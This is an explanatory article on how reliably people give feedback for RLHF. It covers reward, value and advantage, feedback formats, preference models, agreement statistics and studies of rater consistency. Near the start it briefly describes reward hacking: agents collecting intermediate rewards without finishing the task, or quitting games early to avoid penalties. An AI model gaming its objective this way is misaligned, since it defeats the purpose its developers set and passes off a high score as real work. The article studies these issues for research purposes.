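# How reliably people give different kinds of feedback to AI systems

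## What people are asked to judge when they train an AI system

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from people. For example, someone reads two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one, or watches a simulated robot and presses a button when it does well, and a training procedure then adjusts the system to match those judgements. Human feedback is any judgement, correction or example from a person that developers use to train a system, and the people who supply it are called raters. The usual way to train on their judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT.

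People often call all such feedback "preferences", but raters may be judging different things. One may be judging how something turned out, another whether a choice was sensible, and another how things will go from here. Reinforcement learning theory has a separate quantity for each, and there is no reason to expect people to judge all three equally well.

### Why developers use human judgements

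In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns a high total. Somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward, which is easy for chess but harder for many other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to define success in terms of a robot's sensor readings. A rough rule can lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores well without doing the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid penalties.

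Developers could instead show the system what to do, but that requires someone who can do it. Nobody can easily demonstrate a gait for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Judging a behaviour is less demanding than performing it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the rater to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise considers it far easier to tell a good written answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

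Developers do not need human raters when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is known, because they can train the system on the results of the check. Human judgement matters most for tasks where nobody can write such a check. Lambert describes RLHF as now one component of a longer training process that also includes training on these checks.

### RLHF step by step

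The modern procedure largely follows the one that Christiano and colleagues used on simulated robots and Atari video games. It has three parts.

1. Collect judgements. The system acts, and software cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds. A rater sees two clips and picks one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software drops the pair.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a neural network that gives each moment of behaviour a number. Training adjusts it until the clips that people chose tend to have the higher totals.
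3. Train against the reward model. The system goes through ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's output standing in for a hand-written reward.

The reward model saves labour. A learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full, but the model can score any amount once it has learned from a modest number of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Contractors working on other tasks needed three to five seconds to compare a typical pair.

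In their experiments the three parts ran at the same time, so raters kept seeing what the system was currently doing. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

Chatbots are trained in similar steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions and answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new answers from the chatbot. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, use the same human comparisons to adjust the chatbot directly, without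 a separate reward model.

### Reward, value and advantage

A small example separates the quantities that a rater might have in mind. A delivery van stands on a straight road, three moves from its destination. Each move costs 1, except the move that reaches the destination, which earns 50. (The payoffs come from a larger grid task that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, built for an experiment.)

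*Reward* is how good one step is, leaving aside what follows. The van's next move has a reward of −1 whichever direction it takes. *Partial return* is the sum of the rewards in the behaviour shown, so a clip of two ordinary moves has a partial return of −2.

*Value* is the total reward expected from a situation onwards. If the van drives straight to its destination, it loses 1, loses 1 again and then gains 50, so the value of its present position is 48. The value is 49 one move closer and 47 one move further away.

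*Advantage* is how much better or worse an action is than some reference. Where the reference is the best available action, the name is optimal advantage. In symbols, V\*(s) is the value of situation s under the best possible behaviour, and Q\*(s, a) is the total to expect from taking action a there and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The optimal advantage is the difference:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

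It can never be above zero, since nothing beats the best action.

| | Move towards the destination | Move away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the move | −1 | −1 |
| Value of the position it leads to | 49 | 47 |
| Total to expect from the move | 48 | 46 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −2 |

A person who judges only reward cannot tell these two moves apart, but a person who judges the action can see that the wrong turn wastes one move and takes another to undo.

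The sum of the shortfalls over a clip is called *regret*. A clip of two moves towards the destination has a regret of 0, and a clip of two moves away from it has a regret of 4, though both have a partial return of −2.

Researchers also measure advantage against the learner's current behaviour, which gives the same action a different number. Suppose the van turns the wrong way half the time when it is three moves away, and drives correctly everywhere else. On average it will make one wrong turn before it gets through, which lowers the value of the position by 2, to 46. The correct move is still worth 48, so its advantage is now +2 instead of 0. A rater who praises a learner for doing better than usual is applying this standard rather than the optimal one, which marks every departure from perfection.

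These sums include later rewards in full. Many systems instead shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If the factor is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

People often mix up these quantities, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. The word "value" is also ambiguous. Lambert notes that it means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but often means a moral principle in discussions of how AI systems ought to behave, and that papers on RLHF use both senses without always saying which. The van's 48 has no moral content, whereas a rater who marks an answer down for being dishonest is applying a moral value and need not be forecasting anything. Below, "value" means expected future reward unless moral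 values are named.

### Outcome, action and value judgements

Three kinds of judgement correspond roughly to these quantities. An *outcome judgement* is about a result the rater has seen. An *action judgement* is about whether a choice was good given the situation. A *value judgement* is about how well things will go from here, so it requires a prediction.

Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to judge outcomes. They told contractors to select the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it. For the Atari games, they added that raters should ignore how the player had got into its situation. However, the wording of a question does not fully determine what people judge. Contractors who judged a car-racing game tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, not just the number of cars overtaken.

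The judgements differ whenever luck or delay separates a choice from its result. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a poor decision with an excellent outcome. Knox and colleagues also describe two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall and the clip stops before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Counting only what happens in the clips, the first car does better because it has not yet hit anything. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, which requires them to consider what happens after the first one ends.

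Each kind of judgement also requires different knowledge. To judge an outcome, the rater has to see the result and recognise whether it is good or bad. To judge an action, the rater needs some idea of the alternatives and where they lead. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their regret-based account of human choice depends on people being able to recognise good decisions, and that raters with less expertise will be less able to do so. To judge value, the rater has to forecast what will happen, which requires assuming who will be acting. The van's position is worth 48 with a competent driver and 46 with the one who keeps turning the wrong way, so two raters who assume different drivers could disagree about its value while agreeing on every fact about the road.

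Suppose a user with some savings and a credit card debt asks a chatbot whether to pay off the debt at once. The chatbot says yes and works out the interest saved.

- Was the answer correct? The rater can check the arithmetic and the claim about interest. This is the outcome judgement, since the text is the result and the rater has it in front of them.
- Was it the right thing to say? Perhaps the user had mentioned that their job was at risk, and the chatbot should have asked about emergency money first. This is the action judgement.
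- Will the user be better off for it? That depends on whether they follow the advice, whether they lose the job and what they do next. This is the value judgement, and a rater who spends a minute on the exchange will never learn whether they got it right.

The answer could pass the first test and fail the other two. Raters who are asked only to choose the better response have to decide for themselves which of the three tests to apply.

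Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that developers of conversational systems collect preferences about turns in a continuing conversation, then train as if nothing followed the answer, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. This is hard to justify if the score learned from those preferences really is a reward, because a reply such as a clarifying question can be worth giving mainly for what it makes possible later. But if raters had the rest of the conversation in mind when they chose, the score is closer to an advantage, which already includes those later consequences, and simply picking the highest-scoring answer is reasonable.

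### The forms that feedback can take

What to judge is one choice and how to express the judgement is another. The main formats are these:

- In a comparison, the rater says which of two clips or answers is better, sometimes adding by how much.
- In a ranking, the rater puts several in order.
- In a rating, the rater gives a single item a score, such as 1 to 5.
- With binary approval, the rater marks an item as good or bad, as with the thumbs up and thumbs down under a chatbot's reply.
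- In a correction, the rater changes what the system did into something better.
- With action advice, the rater tells the system which action to take in a given situation.
- In a demonstration, the person carries out the task and the system learns from the example.
- In a comment, the rater explains in ordinary language what was good or bad.
- Implicit feedback is behaviour that was not intended as a judgement, such as a facial expression or a repeated question.

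Most of the human feedback used to train language models takes the form of comparisons. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) regard comparisons as a very limited way for people to express themselves. Whether richer formats give better data has to be tested, and the answer varies with the task.

A thumbs up can mean "this is correct" or "this will help", so the format of feedback does not determine what people are judging. Algorithms also interpret the same signal differently. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the early method TAMER treats a trainer's approval as an estimate of the total reward to expect from an action if the learner behaves optimally afterwards, while COACH treats it as a measure of how much better or worse the action is than the learner's current behaviour.

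### From choices to scores

A comparison yields a choice, and the reward model has to produce a number. The link between them is a preference model, a formula that says how likely a person is to choose one option over another given some underlying score. Nearly all RLHF uses a logistic formula, known in this setting as the Bradley–Terry model. If the options have scores s₁ and s₂, then

P(first chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

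Two options with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen, and a difference of 2 raises the probability for the higher-scoring option to about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this relationship to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting a reward model means searching for the scores that make people's choices as probable as possible.

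The formula does not specify what the score is. If raters score the van's two moves by reward, the difference is 0 and their choices should split evenly. If they score by optimal advantage, the difference is 2 and about 88% of choices should favour the move towards the destination. Christiano and colleagues used partial return, the sum of rewards in the clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers partial return alongside two alternatives, regret and the change in expected return. Experiments suggest that partial return is not the best description of how people choose.

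The formula uses only the difference between scores, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Under partial return, adding 2 to every reward in the van's world would not change any predicted choice. But the reward for an ordinary move would rise from −1 to 1, and the van would then get the most reward by driving around forever without delivering anything.

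The plain formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95% even when the choice is obvious.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers about medicine doses and always picks the one that sounds more confident. Shown the same pairs a month later, the rater makes the same picks, and a colleague with the same habit agrees. This feedback has high *reliability*, meaning that the same rater would give the same judgement later, or another rater would give it too. It has low *validity*, because the developer wanted to measure whether the doses were right, but the ratings measure how confident the answers sound.

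Fitting the logistic formula does not reveal the problem. Random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, and the 10% allowance is meant to account for them. But a habit that raters share looks the same as a preference, so the reward model learns it and the chatbot becomes more confident about doses.

Validity also depends on how developers use a judgement. Lambert observes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternative. When a rater rightly picks the less wrong of two wrong answers, the comparison is valid, but it becomes an invalid label if a developer then records that answer as correct.

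Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function may not exist when an output can only be judged by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, as in matters of aesthetics. In such cases, a developer can still check whether raters agree with one another and with their own earlier choices, but has no independent answer to compare those choices with.

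## How to measure whether feedback is reliable

A developer can test feedback in four ways: show items to the same rater again, give the same items to several raters, include items with known answers, and reword or reorder items without changing their meaning. These tests detect different faults, so raters who pass one may fail another.

### Four checks

The simplest check is to give raters the same item more than once and see whether their answers change. Raters who guess, lose concentration or have no settled view will often answer differently. The check misses any mistake that a rater makes every time, so a rater who always prefers the more confident answer about medicine doses would pass. Raters may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should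 get a kidney, and swapped the patients between left and right to make the question harder to recognise.

In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflects real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend showing each rater 15 to 20 items twice, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. That many repeats is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but too few to rank careful raters. With 20 repeats, a rater who agrees with themselves 80% of the time in the long run could score anywhere from 60% to 95% by chance.

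Giving the same item to several raters shows whether a judgement depends on who makes it. This exposes careless raters and items for which the instructions are ambiguous, but it misses errors that all the raters make. Disagreement also does not show whether someone made a mistake or the raters want different things.

Items with known answers are the only check that compares feedback with the truth. Boerstler and colleagues included patients whose lives a transplant would shorten by years, since nobody paying attention would give them the kidney. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) and excluded 183 of 1,410 participants for failing such checks. Easy items like these test attention but reveal little about skill. Harder items can test skill, but developers mostly need human judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check,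 and success on checkable items may not carry over to those questions.

Reordering or rewording what raters see can show whether their feedback depends on things that should not matter. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters compared pairs of chatbot responses and preferred the second in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Raters may favour the response they read last, or stronger chatbots may have written more of the second responses. Showing each pair in both orders would separate these explanations. Rewording is harder to use, because a small change in wording can change the meaning.

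None of the four checks shows whether raters understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could apply their own meaning consistently for months. Comparing their ratings would reveal the disagreement, but a developer would have to ask them what they thought the word meant to find the cause.

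### Agreement beyond chance

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes the agreement that they would reach by luck. *Cohen's kappa* removes that part:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their actual proportion of each answer but assigned the answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

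Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, and each picks the left answer half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. Suppose two other raters screen answers for harmful content, and each marks 90% as safe. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. After correcting for chance, 91% agreement on the second task is barely better than 73% on the first.

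*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. In the first example, D_o is 0.27 and D_e is about 0.5, so alpha is also 0.46. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, whereas Cohen's kappa handles two raters at a time.

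On a scale with several points, some disagreements are worse than others. Alpha and a weighted version of kappa can take this into account. Under the common quadratic weighting, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. A weighted kappa of 0.46 therefore does not mean the same thing as an unweighted kappa of 0.46.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

It is tempting to read 73% agreement as 73% accuracy. Under favourable assumptions the raters are better than that. Suppose every pair contains one better answer, each rater picks it with probability p, and errors are independent and equally likely either way. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

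p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so the raters are right about 84% of the time. Under these assumptions, p = (1 + √κ) / 2 for any balanced two-way choice. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, because two raters who are each wrong 84% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time.

The 84% also depends on every pair being equally hard. Suppose instead that raters know the answer to 46% of the pairs and guess at random on the rest. They agree on all of the pairs they know and half of the others, so agreement is again 73%, but each rater is right only 73% of the time.

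Shared errors make agreement a worse guide to accuracy. Suppose 20% of the pairs contain a fluent mistake that every rater prefers to the correct answer. The raters agree on all of these pairs, so they need to agree on about 66% of the remaining pairs to reach 73% overall. If their errors on the remaining pairs are independent, this means they are right on 79% of those pairs. Their overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.79, or 63%, even though the agreement and kappa are the same as before.

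If two raters agree on 73% of two-way choices and we assume nothing about how errors arise, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the 27% of pairs on which they disagree contribute 13.5 points to their average accuracy. The 73% on which they agree could contribute anything from 0 to 73 points. Agreement sets a useful upper limit, but it takes known answers or other outside evidence to show how close the raters come to it.

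### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

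The scale had a middle option, "about the same", so someone who moved from a slight preference to a tie counted as inconsistent. This makes 68.0% look worse than it would on a forced two-way choice. The researchers also used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences, so ordinary pairs might give a different figure. With only 75 judgements, the margin of error would be about 11 points in each direction even if all of them were independent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

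The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, which they note is close to the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with themselves. A model could exceed that rate, because both of a person's answers contain error and a model's prediction need not. If all the strong preferences were equally noisy, the limit would be nearer 85%, by the formula above.

Larger studies of moral choices also find that people change their answers most often when the choice is close. In the main kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people answered questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks about patients who differed in the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their elderly dependants, their weight and how much they could work afterwards. Six cases came up twice in every session. The researchers measured stability as the percentage of times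 a person gave their more common answer to a repeated case, so the lowest possible score was 50%.

Average stability was at least 99% on three cases where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% on three contested cases. Given how much the participants varied, the lower range means that any two of a person's answers to the same contested case agreed roughly 80% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable throughout.

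People do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste, because they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. The researchers then used all of each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature of a patient. Choices were less stable when the person's weights gave the two patients similar scores (the rank correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.54). Someone who is nearly indifferent between two patients can answer differently on different days without being careless.

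Keswani and colleagues followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated cases about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more the models differed, which suggests that some people were changing how they decided as well as making slips. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients in the cases, while others changed without any clear pattern.

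A developer might want to follow a considered change of mind but average out a lapse of attention, and cannot always tell the two apart from people's choices alone. A person who starts using a simpler rule may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired of answering 60 questions per session. Interviews can help. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), also about kidneys, reports that when interviewers asked for reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count.

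### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Psychologists and survey researchers have two explanations for unstable answers besides carelessness. One is the *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated poorly with their earlier answers.

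A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic described the process in a 1995 article. The person may care about the subject, but the wording or order of the options affects which considerations they think of. In a well-known example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

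A developer can discard a non-attitude because it contains no information about what the person wants. A constructed preference contains some information, and a better question or more time to think might bring out more. Both appear in the data as an answer that changes, so researchers have to judge the item itself to tell them apart.

### Repeated and similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.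 In an appendix, they drew on a wider pool of PRISM pairs. At the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

The most persuasive cases are exact repeats in PRISM, where one person scored the same response from the same chatbot to the same prompt more than once. One rater gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement faults (such as a rater misreading the task) and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

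This sample consists entirely of inconsistent cases, so it cannot show how often people are inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were labeled non-attitudes, but the researchers used that label when they could not imagine anyone having a preference, and small talk fits that description. The matching also did not require the preceding conversation to be the same. One rater scored a reply to a thank-you at 100 once and 50 another time, and may have been thinking of the advice that came before it.

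PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers measured consistency using seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered only three of the pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt deserved a higher harm score, as with two requests for stories about children tormenting a cat, one much more graphic. A rater who noticed the difference and scored the graphic version 20 points higher was still counted as inconsistent, and is included in the 35.7% (240 of 673 pairs of ratings). We can estimate from the appendix that in about 106 of those 240 pairs, the rater had ranked the prompts as the researchers thought they should. The researchers' stricter count doesn't count these as inconsistent and ignores smaller differences on the equivalent prompts. It finds 78 strong inconsistencies in the 673 pairs, or 11.6%.

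Even the three "equivalent" pairs are debatable, and a single researcher decided which pairs qualified. The clearest candidate is a pair of requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored them 100 and 0. But the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, which means many people saw the first as worse. The first request was for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second was for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some raters may have read the first as sabotage and the second as reckless operation.

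A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software gives better evidence that raters' judgements are unstable. The average scores were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. If one prompt were plainly more harmful, the averages should have differed too.

#### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure for their most striking result. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in that person's scores on random sets of prompts. A ratio well below 1 means the person gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, and the researchers treat a higher ratio as a sign of weaker or less stable preferences.

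Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the high-ratio raters changed the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulation with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the low-ratio raters voted and 11 when only the high-ratio raters did. The appendix does not connect these counts to the 18.6%.

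The result shows that the choice of raters can affect many labels, but the removed raters were not necessarily unreliable. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Someone who scores every prompt about self-harm 90 gets a low ratio, while someone who scores a request for prevention advice 5 and a request for methods 95 gets a high one, and could repeat both scores exactly a month later. The measure therefore favours people who judge by topic over people who judge each request on its details. It would take a repeat test to tell whether the high-ratio raters were erratic or discerning. The researchers leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

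### Agreement in preference datasets

Published agreement rates have risen, but much of the rise comes from filtering. For the 2024 HelpSteer2-Preference data, three to five people compared each pair of responses and rated which was better and by how much. The weighted kappa of their raw answers was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Excluding pairs whose average rounded to a tie raised it further, to 0.878.

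Keeping only the most similar answers would raise agreement even among people who were guessing. When five raters choose between two options, at least three will always agree, so keeping three matching answers would give perfect agreement even if all five chose at random. A six-point scale like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference weakens this effect but does not remove it.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Weighted kappa |
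|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Helpfulness of one response | 0.465 at first, 0.791 in the final data |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Which of two responses is better | 0.489 raw, 0.878 after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Which of two responses is better | 0.890 after filtering |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest of these datasets, which contains over 40,000 comparisons. Its raters include people with science degrees, software engineers and fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English. Its kappa of 0.890 was calculated after the same selection of the three closest answers, so it measures agreement in the cleaned dataset, not how often two of these specialists agree when they first see a pair.

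Some of the improvement in agreement does reflect better raters. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control that included removing raters whom the project did not trust or who often disagreed with others. But removing raters who often disagree may also remove those who check the facts.

Agreement is lower for less filtered judgements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons, and 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2. The researchers derived these preferences by subtracting each person's score for one response from their score for the other. Subtraction combines the errors in both scores, which may partly explain why the HelpSteer2 figure is lower than those above.

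Older datasets appear to have been even less reliable. Wang and colleagues note that reward models trained on two early collections, HH-RLHF from 2022 and Open Assistant from 2023, scored no more than 60% on a hard test of choosing the better of two responses, where guessing would give 50%. A comparable model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in which chatbots wrote the responses, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to cleaner judgements.

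### Telling noise from real disagreement

Low agreement between raters can mean that they make mistakes or that they want different things. Suppose raters fall into two equal camps, one preferring short answers and the other detailed ones, and the camps choose differently on 54% of pairs. Two randomly chosen raters are in the same camp half the time, so they agree on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.46, or 73%, of pairs. Raters who share one standard but make independent errors 16% of the time would also agree on 73% of pairs. The difference appears only when everyone judges the same pairs again. Members of the two camps would repeat their own choices every time, while the error-prone raters would do so on only 73% of pairs.

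Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a person's answers from each session, then checked how often two models made the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people matched on 73.4%. For reference, the researchers also generated perfectly consistent answers from a fixed rule, and models fitted to those matched on 88.6%.

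So even a perfectly consistent person would have seemed to disagree with themselves about 11% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a person's rule exactly. Real participants' inconsistency lowered agreement by another 9 percentage points. Differences between people lowered it by a further 6 points. That figure probably understates those differences, because the researchers fitted the models for that comparison to all of a person's sessions, which made the models less noisy.

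In most feedback datasets, several raters judge each item but none judges it twice, so developers often try to infer reliability from disagreement between raters alone. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true preference for each pair from everyone's votes, then estimates how often each rater matches those preferences. It then recalculates the preferences with more weight on the raters who match best, and repeats the process until the estimates settle. Pairs on which reliable raters split count for less in training, though even an evenly divided pair keeps half its weight.

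The procedure assumes that each pair has one true preference and that raters' errors are independent given that preference. Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical device for combining votes, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but the assumption still affects who counts as reliable. If most raters prefer confident mistakes, the procedure will treat those choices as correct and rate the few people who noticed the errors as less reliable. If one group likes short answers and a smaller group likes detail, it will treat the smaller group's taste as inaccuracy. The procedure doesn't use repeated items, which could show that the smaller group is consistent, or items with known answers, which could show that the careful raters are right.

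## Comparing two stretches of behaviour: reward, progress or quality of decisions

When a rater watches two clips and picks one, the choice doesn't show why they picked it. The developer has to assume a reason, and if that assumption is wrong, even perfectly consistent choices can teach a system the wrong thing.

A person comparing two clips may add up the rewards in each, judge how much progress each makes, or judge whether the decisions in each are good. Experiments suggest that people do more than add up rewards. It is harder to tell whether they are judging progress or decisions, since good decisions usually lead to progress.

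### Four formulas for the same choice

Suppose a clip starts in situation s₀, ends in situation s_T, and earns a reward r at each step. Each formula below gives the clip a score to put into the logistic formula introduced earlier.

*Partial return*, in symbols, is:

Σ r(s_t, a_t)

*Regret* is:

Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

Lower regret is better, so the score is regret with its sign reversed. Some researchers call it the cumulative advantage because it is the sum of the optimal advantages.

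*Change in expected return* is what the clip earned plus the value of where it ended, minus the value of where it started:

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀)

This is the closest of the four to the everyday idea of progress.

*Bootstrapped return* is what the clip earned plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow:

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

The missing star matters, because V is whatever the rater expects, which may be mistaken or may assume a mediocre driver.

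For the delivery van three moves from its destination, the formulas give these scores for a single move:

| Score | Move towards the destination | Move away from it | Predicted share choosing the move towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Regret, sign reversed | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| Bootstrapped return, accurate forecast | 48 | 46 | 88% |

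The last three agree because the road is predictable and the rater forecasts correctly. But suppose the rater expects the careless driver from the earlier example, who turns the wrong way half the time when three moves away. The position after a wrong turn is then worth only 45, because the van has to pass the difficult spot again. The bootstrapped returns become 48 and 44, and the predicted share rises to 98%. The share for regret stays at 88%, because regret is always calculated as if the driving from then on were the best possible.

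Regret and change in expected return give identical scores whenever the result of each action is certain, but they differ when luck is involved. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues consider a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better decision. A clip of the gamble then has zero regret whether it wins or loses, and a clip of the safe action has a regret of 0.5. Change in expected return ranks the winning gamble first, the safe action second and the losing gamble last.

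Partial return ranks the three clips in the same order as change in expected return, but it would still rank them in that order if the prize were 9, which would make the gamble a bad bet. A rater who always ranked clips by partial return could therefore answer every possible comparison without revealing whether the system should gamble. Occasional inconsistency would help, because the logistic formula is used to estimate the size of a difference from how often people choose the lower-scoring clip. Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret, given unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips, reveal which actions are best even if the rater is always consistent.

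Partial return and regret predict the same choice in one case, when two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no luck, because there is nothing left to forecast. Their predictions can differ when clips stop partway.

### Which formula fits people's choices

To compare partial return with regret, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and taught them a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. The instructions stated the scores in dollars. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the game. An ordinary move costs $1 and a move onto brick costs $2, while coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. Participants drove the van themselves on several practice maps before judging anything.

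Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers. They also removed people who did poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The researchers first grouped pairs by their gap in partial return. In the two groups with enough data to test, people tended to choose the clip that had improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. If people had considered only the rewards in the clips, the value of the start and end positions should have made no difference within a group.

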